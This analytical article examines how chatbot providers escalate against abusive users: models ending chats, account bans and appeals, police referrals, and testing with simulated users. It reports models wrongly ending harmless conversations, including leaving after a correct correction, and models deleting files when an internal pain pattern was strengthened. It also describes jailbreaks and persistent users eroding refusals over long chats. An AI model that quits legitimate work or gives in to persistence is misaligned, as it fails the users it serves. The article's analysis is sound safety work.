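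Models left conversations for many reasons unrelated to danger or cruelty. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, apparently because of low confidence in its ability to give accurate information. Models also left when users asked for role-play, insisted on playing the assistant, or wrote something disgusting. The researchers set aside 728 conversations about fish dying from farts, probably all from one user.

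To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages in 163 categories. The median OpenAI model left the conversation 1.7% of the time, the median Anthropic model 2.2%, and the median freely available model 3.9%. These results are little help in predicting how models respond to repeated abuse, the situation for which a ladder needs this step, because BailBench uses only single messages and, as the researchers acknowledge, leaves out abusive users.

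Leaving and refusing were also partly separate. In the replayed conversations, models left without refusing up to 13% of the time. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more, and on BailBench the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 0–2% to as much as 34%. If that held for larger models, a model might still end the chat after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing.

The figures for leaving without a refusal are less certain than they look, because the researchers could not observe leaving and refusing together when the model left using the tool or the set phrase. They measured refusals separately and multiplied the probability of leaving by the probability of not refusing. If a model refuses a message half the time and leaves half the time, this gives a 25% chance of leaving without a refusal, but the real figure is zero if the model leaves only when it would otherwise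 have refused.

### Setting the threshold

Between 0.06% and 7% there is a factor of more than 100. For a company, this is the difference between a step that hardly anyone meets and one that ruins the product. Suppose 1,000 out of every million conversations deserve to end:

| Share of conversations the model ends | Conversations ended | Wrongful endings, at least | Deserved endings missed, at least |
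|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| 7% | 70,000 | 69,000 | 0 |

These are the best possible results at each rate because they assume that the model ends persistently abusive conversations before any others. A company that knows roughly how common persistent abuse is on its service can therefore spot a bad threshold without reading any conversations. If the model ends ten times as many conversations as there are abusive ones, at least nine in ten endings are wrong.

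Long conversations need extra care because the model could wrongly end the chat at any message, so the risk grows with each one. If this happens at one message in 1,000, a user who sends ten messages has a 1% chance of losing the conversation, and a user who sends 200 in a programming session has an 18% chance.

The choice of words matters too, since Ensign and colleagues found that rates varied substantially with the wording of the prompt as well as the method. A company can't take the rate from another model or from an earlier version of its own instructions. It should also avoid asking the model whether it wants to leave, because a model's inclination to leave covers disgust, confusion and embarrassment over its own errors. The conditions should be events that anyone reading the chat could check:

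- The model has refused the request, or asked the user to stop being cruel, at least twice.
- It has then warned the user that the chat will close.
- The user has done the same thing again after the warning.
- The user shows no sign of being in crisis.
- There is no harmless task left that the model could help with.

The warning does the most to prevent wrongful endings because it gives users a chance to respond before the model acts on its first impression. A novelist who learns that the chat is about to close, for example, can explain the scene or drop it.

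Strict conditions conflict with the idea that a model should be free to leave. Ensign and colleagues describe a model that says it wants to leave an abusive conversation but still has to answer, and they see an exit as a way to extend norms of consent to AI. On that view, requiring two refusals and a warning before the model can leave is a drawback. Anthropic accepts this drawback for the sake of users by allowing an exit only as a last resort, which is reasonable as long as nobody knows whether the model has interests that could be harmed.

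### What an ending does to a persistent user

An ending shows the user that the warning was real, and it draws a clearer limit than another refusal. It also leaves less room for persistence, but only to the extent that starting again takes effort. Suppose each attempt at a forbidden answer has a 1% chance of success and the user is willing to send 40 messages:

| What happens | Attempts in 40 messages | Chance that at least one succeeds |
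|---|---|---|
| The chat never ends | 40 | 33% |
| The chat ends after four attempts, and each new chat needs six messages of set-up | 16 | 15% |
| The chat ends after four attempts, and no set-up is necessary | 40 | 33% |

Ending the chat more than halves the risk in the second case but does not change it in the third. It is therefore most useful against users who wear the model down over a long conversation and least useful against those who paste in a ready-made jailbreak.

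Abuse doesn't require any set-up either, so a user who enjoys insulting Claude can continue in a new chat within seconds. Ending the conversation also doesn't make an angry user wait a day, which might help them calm down.

Ending a chat can also leave someone without help. Ensign and colleagues cite earlier work on the emotional impact of a robot ending an interaction that the person wanted to continue. A lonely user who swears at a chatbot after a bad day may feel rejected when the chat ends. This is a good reason to keep the notice short and neutral, and to tell the user they can start again.

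### The 2026 rule against cruelty to models

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule, in force since 12 November, that forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The announcement exempts ordinary frustration, testing and dark creative themes, so a novelist can have Claude write a scene in which somebody torments a robot.

Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude is the last item in a section on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct. Other items cover promoting suicide, bullying individuals and glorifying animal cruelty. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) argues that this placement is itself significant, because it lists mistreatment of a language model alongside cruelty to people and animals.

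Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending conversations, but the policy as a whole also lets it warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or limit, suspend or terminate their access. The policy also covers people who use Claude through other companies' products. The tool that ends conversations on Claude.ai and Claude Code can't enforce the policy there, so Anthropic would have to rely on those companies or on account sanctions.

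The requirement that the cruelty have no discernible purpose is the hardest to apply. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how Anthropic will judge borderline cases. Someone who tells Claude 200 times that it is worthless may be a researcher, a bored teenager or a person who likes being cruel, and the messages look the same. Claude can ask the user why they are doing it. When a request is harmful, asking about intentions teaches a dishonest user what to say, but here a lie gets the user nothing dangerous, so there is little harm in Claude believing someone who claims to be testing it.

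### The welfare argument

Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly in case Claude has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. In tests before the release of Opus 4, the model preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed what looked like distress when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. These behaviors appeared mostly when users persisted after the model had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

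These results are weak evidence of suffering. Developers train models to refuse harmful tasks, so successful training would produce an aversion to them whether or not the model feels anything. Estimates of the chance that Claude is conscious also vary widely. According to Goa, Anthropic's internal estimates for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranged from 0.15% to 15%. When asked, Opus 4.6 estimated its own chance at 15–20%.

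Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, states in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs do not feel or suffer, and he objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain. His certainty goes beyond the evidence, but his objection does weaken the model's estimate of itself as evidence, because a model that has learned from its training that it may be conscious will say so when asked.

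The welfare argument can still hold, because it depends on how little harm ending a chat does as much as on the probability that Claude can suffer. Suppose Claude ends 600 chats, 500 rightly and 100 wrongly. If there is a 15% chance that Claude can suffer, the expected number of ended chats that were harming it is 75. Ending all 600 is then worthwhile if an abusive chat is at least 1.3 times as bad for Claude as a wrongful ending is for a user. If the chance is 0.15%, the abusive chat has to be 133 times as bad. The case for ending chats rarely and accurately is therefore fairly good even at low probabilities, but ending many harmless chats is justified only if the model's suffering is much more likely or more severe.

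The calculation assumes that ending a chat helps the model, which is also uncertain. Ending it prevents very little abuse if the user resumes in a new chat. Goa also reports that Opus 4.6 expressed a sense that the conversational instance "dies" when a chat ends. Anyone who treats a model's apparent distress as evidence of suffering should also take this seriously as a reason against ending chats.

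Davies asks why cruelty to Claude is possible at all, since the way Claude processes words is a design choice and Anthropic could just tell it that words can never hurt it. If Anthropic replies that it can't control Claude's inner life to that degree, Davies answers that it can't align Claude either. But a company may be able to shape a model's behaviour without controlling everything that happens inside it. Telling Claude that words can never hurt it would certainly change what it writes about insults, though finding out whether this changed anything else would be as hard as finding out whether Claude suffers.

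Research on models' internal workings hasn't settled whether they feel anything. SmarterArticles describes *The Pain Axis* (2026), in which Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg examined 25 freely available models. They found an internal pattern that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When they strengthened this pattern, models chose far more often to delete files, including their own weights (the numbers that make up the model). The pattern therefore affects choices as well as wording, but a model could learn it from human writing about pain and act on it without feeling anything.

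A project called the AI Torture Chamber, which went viral in late September 2026, used the same pattern to make models write about their own agony. It ran on models that anyone can download, and neither Anthropic's rule nor its chat-ending tool can affect what people do to those models.

### Whether the rule humanises machines

Much of the criticism concerns people rather than Claude. In *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, Harkness (2026) warns that the policy could humanise AI. Elgan (2026), in *Is AI conscious?*, contrasts the parts of the policy that protect people from AI with a rule that protects AI from people. William Hughes, in The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a broken toaster.

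Suleyman develops this worry most fully. In an August 2025 essay, which Willison quotes, he argues that belief in conscious AI will lead people to campaign for AI rights, and that AI should never trigger empathy by claiming to suffer. In his 2026 essay, he speculates that a system which believes it has rights may be impossible to control. By contrast, Ensign and colleagues speculate that models may be more likely to act out in situations that conflict with their preferences, and that an exit could build goodwill between humans and AI. Neither the essays nor the study tests which effect is larger.

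Some people defend the rule without assuming that Claude can suffer. Goa quotes Jackson Stakeman, a general manager at the AI services firm Sparq, who calls debates about consciousness a trap and says AI systems reflect what people put into them. SmarterArticles suggests that the rule might protect users, since being cruel could shape their habits, or the people they talk to later. This argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that being cruel to a chatbot makes someone crueller to people. It also fits badly with the exemptions, because a user who swears at Claude every day out of frustration is also practising a bad habit.

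The rule has even less support as a way to get users better answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* cites a 2024 paper in which rude prompts often lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 test in which ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly after the rudest prompts and 80.8% after the politest, but the test had only 50 questions, so the gap is two questions.

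Designers can meet much of the objection about humanising the AI through the wording of its final message. The AI can give the user a true reason, such as "I'm ending this chat because the insults continued after my warning." If it instead claims a feeling, as in "I can't take any more of this", it encourages a cruel user to come back and continue the abuse.

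## Acting on the account: warnings, suspension, closure and appeal

Ending a chat costs a persistent user very little, because the next chat is a click away. A longer-lasting sanction has to apply to the account. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a series of account sanctions, which OpenAI describes in its help centre and Anthropic on its support pages:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A notice about activity that may conflict with the rules, sometimes with a deadline for putting it right | A notice that the user's prompts seem to violate the usage policy |
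| Partial limits | Loss of a feature, such as sharing conversations by link | Slower or limited access |
| Suspension | A "temporary safety suspension" | Suspension of a user, or a hold on a whole organisation |
| Closure | Permanent closure for a policy violation or repeated misuse | Termination, for example after repeated violations |
| Appeal | A link in the email about each sanction, with an online form as a back-up for warnings and closures | An email to contest a warning, or a form that banned users can reach by logging in |

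Neither company promises to take these steps in order. OpenAI offers a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for some violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the severity of the violation, the user's earlier violations, and legal requirements as factors in choosing a sanction. Anthropic reserves the right to use any of its sanctions as soon as it suspects a violation.

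These rules don't state how many warnings come before a suspension, how long a suspension lasts or when a warning expires. This vagueness makes it harder for users to plan around the early steps, but it also weakens deterrence. A company can keep its general rules flexible and still make each warning specific: "If you ask again for help tracking someone secretly, we will suspend your account for three days."

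### The violence measures of October 2026

OpenAI already bans users once it determines that they have violated its rules on violent activity. *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which OpenAI published on 30 October 2026, announces two steps below a ban. ChatGPT will be able to close a chat automatically when the user seems preoccupied with violence or with seriously hurting somebody. After it has closed several chats this way, OpenAI may pause the account temporarily.

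The pause is for people whose messages worry the company but may not break a rule. Someone who talks every night about shooting a former boss may never ask for help doing it. A ban would be hard to justify at that point, and ending each chat would change little.

The post also describes limits on what ChatGPT will tell users, however they behave. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, adds that people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems that someone could misuse, even if the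 question looks harmless. If OpenAI's age prediction wrongly treats adults as teenagers, they can prove their age through Persona, a verification company.

OpenAI promised to start introducing the measures within weeks, but gave no date for any individual measure. Its help centre now links to a page on why ChatGPT "ended your conversation or temporarily suspended your account over concerns about violence", which suggests that at least part of the system is in use or close to it. OpenAI's announcement gave no count of chats ended or accounts suspended.

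The announcement also did not define the warning signs or specify how many ended chats lead to a pause. The period over which OpenAI counts ended chats could matter even more. Suppose a crime novelist has 100 chats a month about violent scenes, the system wrongly ends one in 200 of them, and three ended chats bring a pause. The novelist has about a 1.4% chance of a pause in any given month if the count restarts monthly, but about a 94% chance of one within a year if the count runs for the whole year. These figures assume independent errors, and repeated errors about the same book would raise the risk.

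### Child sexual abuse material

OpenAI penalizes uploads of child sexual abuse material more severely than requests for it. In a report to European regulators, the company gives uploading such material as an example of an egregious violation for which it terminates the account. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that people who seek the material through ChatGPT may first get a warning or a temporary suspension, and that repeated violations may lead to permanent removal.

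One reason to treat uploads more severely is that a company can often be nearly certain what they contain. Software can compare an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images.

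A written request is harder to interpret because a survivor, a social worker or a novelist may use the same words as an offender. The model can refuse all of them until the purpose is clearer, and a warning makes sense in these ambiguous cases. If someone has plainly asked for sexual images of a child, the company should skip the warning and suspend the account while staff review it.

Closing the account also isn't enough when a child may be in danger. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company's investigators send further information to the American centre when they find evidence of ongoing abuse. Anthropic also reports cases where a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse, even if nobody has uploaded an image.

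### The Tumbler Ridge case

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows the limits of account closure most clearly. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's actions in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025, an automatic system detected the future attacker's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account that month but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

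The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban missed. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in and around the British Columbia town, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the victims were five students and a teacher at a school, and the attacker's mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. About two dozen others were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

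The parties dispute how OpenAI decided not to refer the case to police. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that its investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played a part in it.

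What ChatGPT told the attacker is also uncertain. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) describes a *Mother Jones* article that vividly recounts the alleged conversations without disclosing its sources.

In the letter, O'Leary concedes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI had loosened its criteria because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT.

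The case also shows that a company can lose track of a person's history when it closes their account. The second account carried no record of the first, so a new violent message there would have looked like a first offence. Before closing an account over violence, staff should decide whether to contact the police, save the evidence and look for the person's other accounts. They should also assign someone to watch for the person's return. They should still close the account, since continued access could help the person prepare.

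### When to tell the police or a parent

Today, OpenAI sends the most worrying cases from ordinary review to a more thorough investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 is hard to interpret. The company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the looser criteria increased the number. It also did not say how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data on the second half of 2026 and anonymised examples.

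Looser criteria will catch more attackers but also send more harmless people to the police. Suppose staff investigate 1,000 people, five of whom would go on to attack someone:

| Criteria | People referred | Future attackers among them | Harmless people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Loose | 200 | 4 | 196 |

In this invented example, the looser criteria add two attackers and 148 harmless people to the referrals. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. A quiet visit does little harm compared with the murder it might prevent, but an armed raid on a novelist could kill someone. A referral should therefore include the user's actual words, the context and the reviewers' doubts, so that officers can respond in proportion.

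Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting the companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would reduce the suspicion that a company keeps quiet to protect its image. It could also lead to over-reporting, because the company would risk punishment for missing a threat, while most of the harm from a needless report would fall on the user.

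OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its systems and trained reviewers find signs of acute distress, though these parents can't read the conversations. Since July 2026, it has also told them when it bans a teenager for violating its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). It is working on a similar notice for parents of teenagers whose accounts it pauses for repeatedly discussing violence.

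Notifying a parent may deter a teenager more than losing the account would, because it exposes a chat that is normally private. It may also get the teenager help. But some teenagers talk about violence because somebody at home is hurting them, and a message to that person could make things worse. Staff should read the conversation for signs of this before they contact anyone.

### Warnings that users never see

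A warning can't work if it goes to a spam folder. *OpenAI Bans Plus Subscriber for "Cyber Abuse" With No In-App Warning* reports a complaint from a ChatGPT subscriber who used the service for work and learned of a permanent ban only when trying to log in. OpenAI had sent four emails, which all went to spam. Repeating a warning through the same channel adds little protection, because a filter that catches the first email will probably catch the others.

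Other complaints come from OpenAI's public forum. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a programmer reports receiving a suspension email that mentioned an earlier warning, which they could not find. The programmer suspects the cause was a moderation bot connected to ChatGPT through their account. If so, they may have received a strike for trying to remove other people's abusive messages. Another thread, *What is the logic behind the account suspension?*, discusses a suspension that came without an email notice.

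These complaints can't show how often such failures happen, because people who receive a fair warning rarely write about it and readers can't check what a banned user asked the model. Some complaints may also be invented. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real* reports that Anthropic denied a widely shared claim about one of its bans.

The remedy takes so little work that it is worth adopting without knowing the rate. The company can show a warning inside the product, above the box where the user types, and require a click before the next message. The American copyright scheme similarly made customers acknowledge its later alerts. An email can serve as a second copy. Until the user has seen the warning, further violations should not bring a heavier sanction, unless the danger is grave enough to justify skipping the warning.

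### Reasons and appeals

Users need to know the reason for a ban to contest it. OpenAI's help centre tells users to look for the reason in the notice they receive, but its moderation page says only that the company "may" notify people with details and reasons. In *Account Deactivated*, a forum user complains that support staff gave conflicting answers and that OpenAI rejected an appeal without explanation. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a paying customer reports losing an account over alleged child abuse content while writing adult fiction whose characters were all at least 22.

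A useful notice names the rule, the date and the conversation that led to the sanction. A novelist who is told only "You violated our child safety policy" doesn't know what led to the sanction. If the notice also says "We closed your account because of the story you wrote on 3 November", the novelist can point to the characters' ages. The company may need to withhold details that would help a dangerous user avoid detection or learn of a police investigation, but it can usually still identify the rule.

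Anthropic's published figures show how often its users contest bans. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes its appeal figures for the same period:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
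| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become more willing to correct its mistakes. A change in the mix of cases could also explain the increase, because the totals cover more than harmful requests and abuse of the model. They include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and for breaking the terms of service.

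We also can't infer from the success rate what share of all bans was wrong. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and all of those appeals succeeded, the 42,000 successes would imply 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of the total. If only one in ten appealed, the 42,000 successes would imply 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7%. Many people may not bother to appeal if they can open another free account in a minute. To find the error rate, a company would have to review a random sample of all its bans, including uncontested ones.

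Someone who was not involved in the original decision should handle the appeal and read the conversation instead of running the same classifier again. If the appeal succeeds, the company should delete the strike as well as restore the account, because a strike left on the record would make the penalty for the next false positive harsher. OpenAI promises to reverse the sanction when an appeal succeeds.

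### When a ban stops someone's work

People increasingly keep paid work in these accounts, so they can lose much more than a subscription when an account is wrongly closed. The forum user whose appeal failed also asked OpenAI to restore work connected to the account. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes reports of whole companies losing access to Claude at once, and questions whether billing stops when access does.

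Anthropic reduces part of the damage from a ban by letting users with a banned individual account log in to export their data, although it may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. This is a good default because users can recover a thesis or a customer list without being able to ask the model anything new. The company should withhold only material that is dangerous or illegal to possess.

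When a business builds a product on a model, its customers' violations count against it. Anthropic bases its warnings to these businesses on violations across their entire account. If one conversation in 1,000 violates the rules, a tutoring app with 200,000 conversations a month would have 200 violations a month, while a person with 100 conversations a month would average one violation every ten months. A fixed limit of ten violations a month would suspend the app and cut off all its customers, including those who followed the rules.

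A limit based on the share of conversations with violations is fairer, provided that a single grave violation still leads to a review. The business can also attach an anonymous code to each customer's messages, so that the model's developer can ask the business to block one customer. If the business refuses, the developer has a much better reason to suspend the whole account. On an employer's account, the developer can likewise suspend only the employee who asked for malware and notify the administrator.

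### Ban evasion

Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and other users from giving them access. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones. After Tumbler Ridge, it promised to improve this detection and to focus on the people who pose the highest risk.

That priority is sensible, because detection harms innocent people when a company applies it to everyone. Suppose that 10 million people open accounts in a month, including 100 whom the company has banned for violence. A system that recognises 80 of them but wrongly matches one in every 10,000 other people would produce about 1,080 matches, only about 7% of them correct. The people wrongly matched might share a computer, an address or a payment card with a banned person.

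The company should therefore treat a match between a new account and a banned one as a reason to investigate. It can ask staff to compare the accounts, or limit the new account until the user verifies their identity. Requiring identity documents from every user would make evasion harder, but it would also deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone asking how to leave a violent partner. These checks are rarely worthwhile when the ban was for insulting the model, because the ban has already achieved its purpose if the returning user behaves.

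### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act contains rules on most of these steps, but the rules depend on the kind of service. A hosting service stores information that users provide. An online platform also makes that information available to the public, as a social network does. A private chat does not fit neatly into either category:

| Duty under the Act | Who has it | Does it cover a private chat? |
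|---|---|---|
| Warn users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, then suspend them for a reasonable period (Article 23) | Online platforms | Probably not, because the chat isn't public |
| Give specific reasons for suspending or closing an account over its content, and explain how to contest the decision (Article 17) | Hosting services, including platforms | Only if storing the chat counts as hosting, which is unsettled |
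| Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not leave the decision entirely to software (Article 20) | Online platforms | Probably not, for the same reason as Article 23 |
| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety (Article 18) | Hosting services, including platforms | Only if storing the chat counts as hosting |

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", bringing it under the strictest regime of the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. They include risk assessment and reduction, independent audits, data access and public reporting. OpenAI must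 comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

None of these added duties gives a banned user a right to a warning or an appeal. They may still affect account sanctions indirectly, since an auditor examining how the company reduces risks could ask about wrongful bans. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai because Anthropic considers the rest to be outside the Act.

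Users in Europe therefore can't count on the Act to protect them from an unexplained ban over a private chat, but a company can still follow its rules voluntarily. Article 23 is particularly useful for counting strikes, because it makes platforms consider the number of violations alongside their gravity, the share of the user's content that was illegal, and the user's intention where they can identify it. It also lets platforms set stricter rules for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse, so a duty to warn most users first need not delay closing a dangerous account.

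## Building the ladder into a model and testing it

A company that has settled its steps and thresholds still has to make a system follow them. It has four ways to do so:

| Method | Information available | Consistency | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the model | The current conversation, plus any history the company adds | High at first, lower as the chat gets longer | The model overlooks a step, or a user talks it out of one |
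| Training on example conversations | The current conversation | Needs no reminder, but varies in situations unlike the examples | Each change to the ladder requires more training |
| A tool the model may call | The current conversation, plus whatever the tool sends back | The tool always does the same thing, but the model chooses when to call it | The model forgets the tool, or calls it too soon |
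| A separate classifier that keeps the count | Every conversation on the account | The same threshold for everyone | It misreads the context and repeats its false positives |

### Written instructions

Instructions are the easiest of the four to change, and they can have a large effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without instructions and to 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses on Claude.ai. The instructions cut harmful responses by about nine tenths, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%.

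Those tests used single messages. Over a long conversation, models become less reliable at following earlier instructions. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models rules such as writing without pronouns, then had a simulated user ask 50 questions in a row. With one rule, the share of replies that obeyed it fell by 26% on average between the first reply and the last. When the user added rules one at a time, up to three, the share that obeyed all of them fell by 63%. Models may keep following safety rules better than rules about pronouns, because developers train them on safety. But a ladder resembles the test with added rules, since the model has to keep track of what it has refused, whether it has given a warning and what it said would happen next.

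Accuracy returned to its starting level whenever a new rule replaced an old one, which suggests that models follow recent instructions best. *SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that handle images as well as text, also found that reminders helped models keep to a safety policy. The company's software can therefore insert one line after each step instead of relying on a long document at the start of the chat. After the first warning, for example, it could insert, "You have warned this user once. If they ask for this again, end the chat."

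Instructions seem to work best for behaviour that can be described explicitly. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on simulated conversations with teenagers, with and without a prompt that gave the user's age and a set of safety rules. The prompt reduced failures related to emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. So an instruction never to end a chat with someone in crisis is of little use if the model doesn't detect the crisis.

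### Training on whole conversations

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that most safety training uses short examples that reward the model for refusing a single harmful prompt well. A model trained this way gets no practice at a fifth refusal, which should differ from the first. By then, the model should have stopped offering alternatives and may need to close the chat. Without training for that situation, it falls back on other habits, such as being helpful and staying consistent with what it has already written.

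Models that refuse a harmful request at first can give in when the user persists. Salmani and Lewis had each of three freely available models talk to a copy of itself that played a user with a fixed harmful aim. A classifier judged 85–100% of the first replies safe, compared with 38–61% of the sixth replies and 15–44% of the fifty-first. The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversations went on, so the model's own earlier concessions probably contributed to the decline.

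A ladder that ends the chat would prevent the worst of this, but not all of it, because the decline began at around the second reply. The experiment covered only two harmful requests and fairly small models, and it didn't compare training methods, so it can't show that single-message training caused the decline. Stronger models have a milder version of the problem. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 occasionally relaxed a limit it had already set.

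Length alone may not cause the problem. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusal rates for single messages with those during longer, multi-step tasks. Across eight models, the rates differed by about six percentage points on average, and neither was consistently higher. But nobody argues with the model during these tasks, so training for a ladder needs examples in which a user objects, not just longer ones.

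*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a useful way to build training examples. It finds the first reply in a conversation that breaks a rule, then makes two examples: the conversation up to the reply before it, labelled safe, and the same conversation with the bad reply added, labelled unsafe. The project used these pairs to train a separate filter, but a developer could also use them to teach a chatbot where it went wrong. The examples should also include long conversations in which the model should not escalate, such as one in which a nurse explains why she asked about an overdose. Otherwise the model may learn to escalate in any long conversation about a sensitive subject.

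Training can teach the model to stand by a refusal and remain civil, while software decides which step comes next. Exact numbers, such as how many warnings to give, should be set in the software so that a company can change them without retraining the model.

### A tool the model may call

A tool for ending chats requires almost no extra computing, but Ensign and colleagues warn that models can forget it over long conversations, where it is most likely to be needed. Asking the model after every message whether it wants to leave avoids this problem, but takes much more computing and produced the false exits described earlier. The model's answer can also depend on whether the question mentions leaving or continuing first.

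The company can keep the model from ending some chats too early by having the tool check the log for a warning before it closes a chat. If the log contains no warning, the tool leaves the chat open and returns a message instructing the model to warn the user first. It can also return the number of strikes on the account.

Ensign and colleagues suggest two gentler options. The system could impose a timeout on a single chat, or the model could stay silent until the user calms down or changes the subject. Silence is a suitable response to insults because it gives the user no reaction to enjoy. The interface would have to show that the chat is still open, or users would think the service had crashed.

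### A classifier that keeps the count

A classifier outside the model can count violations across conversations without showing the model a user's history. Mishra and colleagues designed theirs to run alongside filters that check single messages. When a conversation's score gets too high, the classifier can trigger a warning, add a log entry or switch the chat to a stricter policy.

Such classifiers often perform better in development than in use. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 was almost perfect on artificial attacks but did poorly on human-written ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, 2026) found a similar problem with harmless conversations. One detector scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, at telling human-written attacks from artificial harmless conversations. With realistic harmless conversations, it worked best on single messages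 and got worse with more context. A company should therefore set its threshold using ordinary conversations from its own service.

The company can divide the work so that the classifier and the model correct each other. The classifier proposes a step, and the model can delay it after reading something the classifier missed, such as a novelist's explanation of the request. But the model should not be able to delete a strike, because a user could then persuade it to clear the record.

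### Simulated users

Before release, the company needs to test the ladder on users who react to it. Another language model usually plays the user. At Anthropic, policy experts write a description of the user's character, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes the messages. Tests of a ladder need at least these users:

| Simulated user | A good result | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making the same harmful request | The system refuses, states the limit, warns and ends the chat | The model gives in, or repeats the same warning indefinitely |
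| Apologises after a warning and asks for help with a CV | The model helps with the CV | The model brings up the earlier request, or ends the chat |
| Explains a legitimate purpose | The model gives the help that is safe, and the user gets no strike | The system treats the explanation as another attempt, or the model drops all caution |
| Swears at the model and hints at suicide | The model stays and offers support | The system counts the insults and closes the chat |

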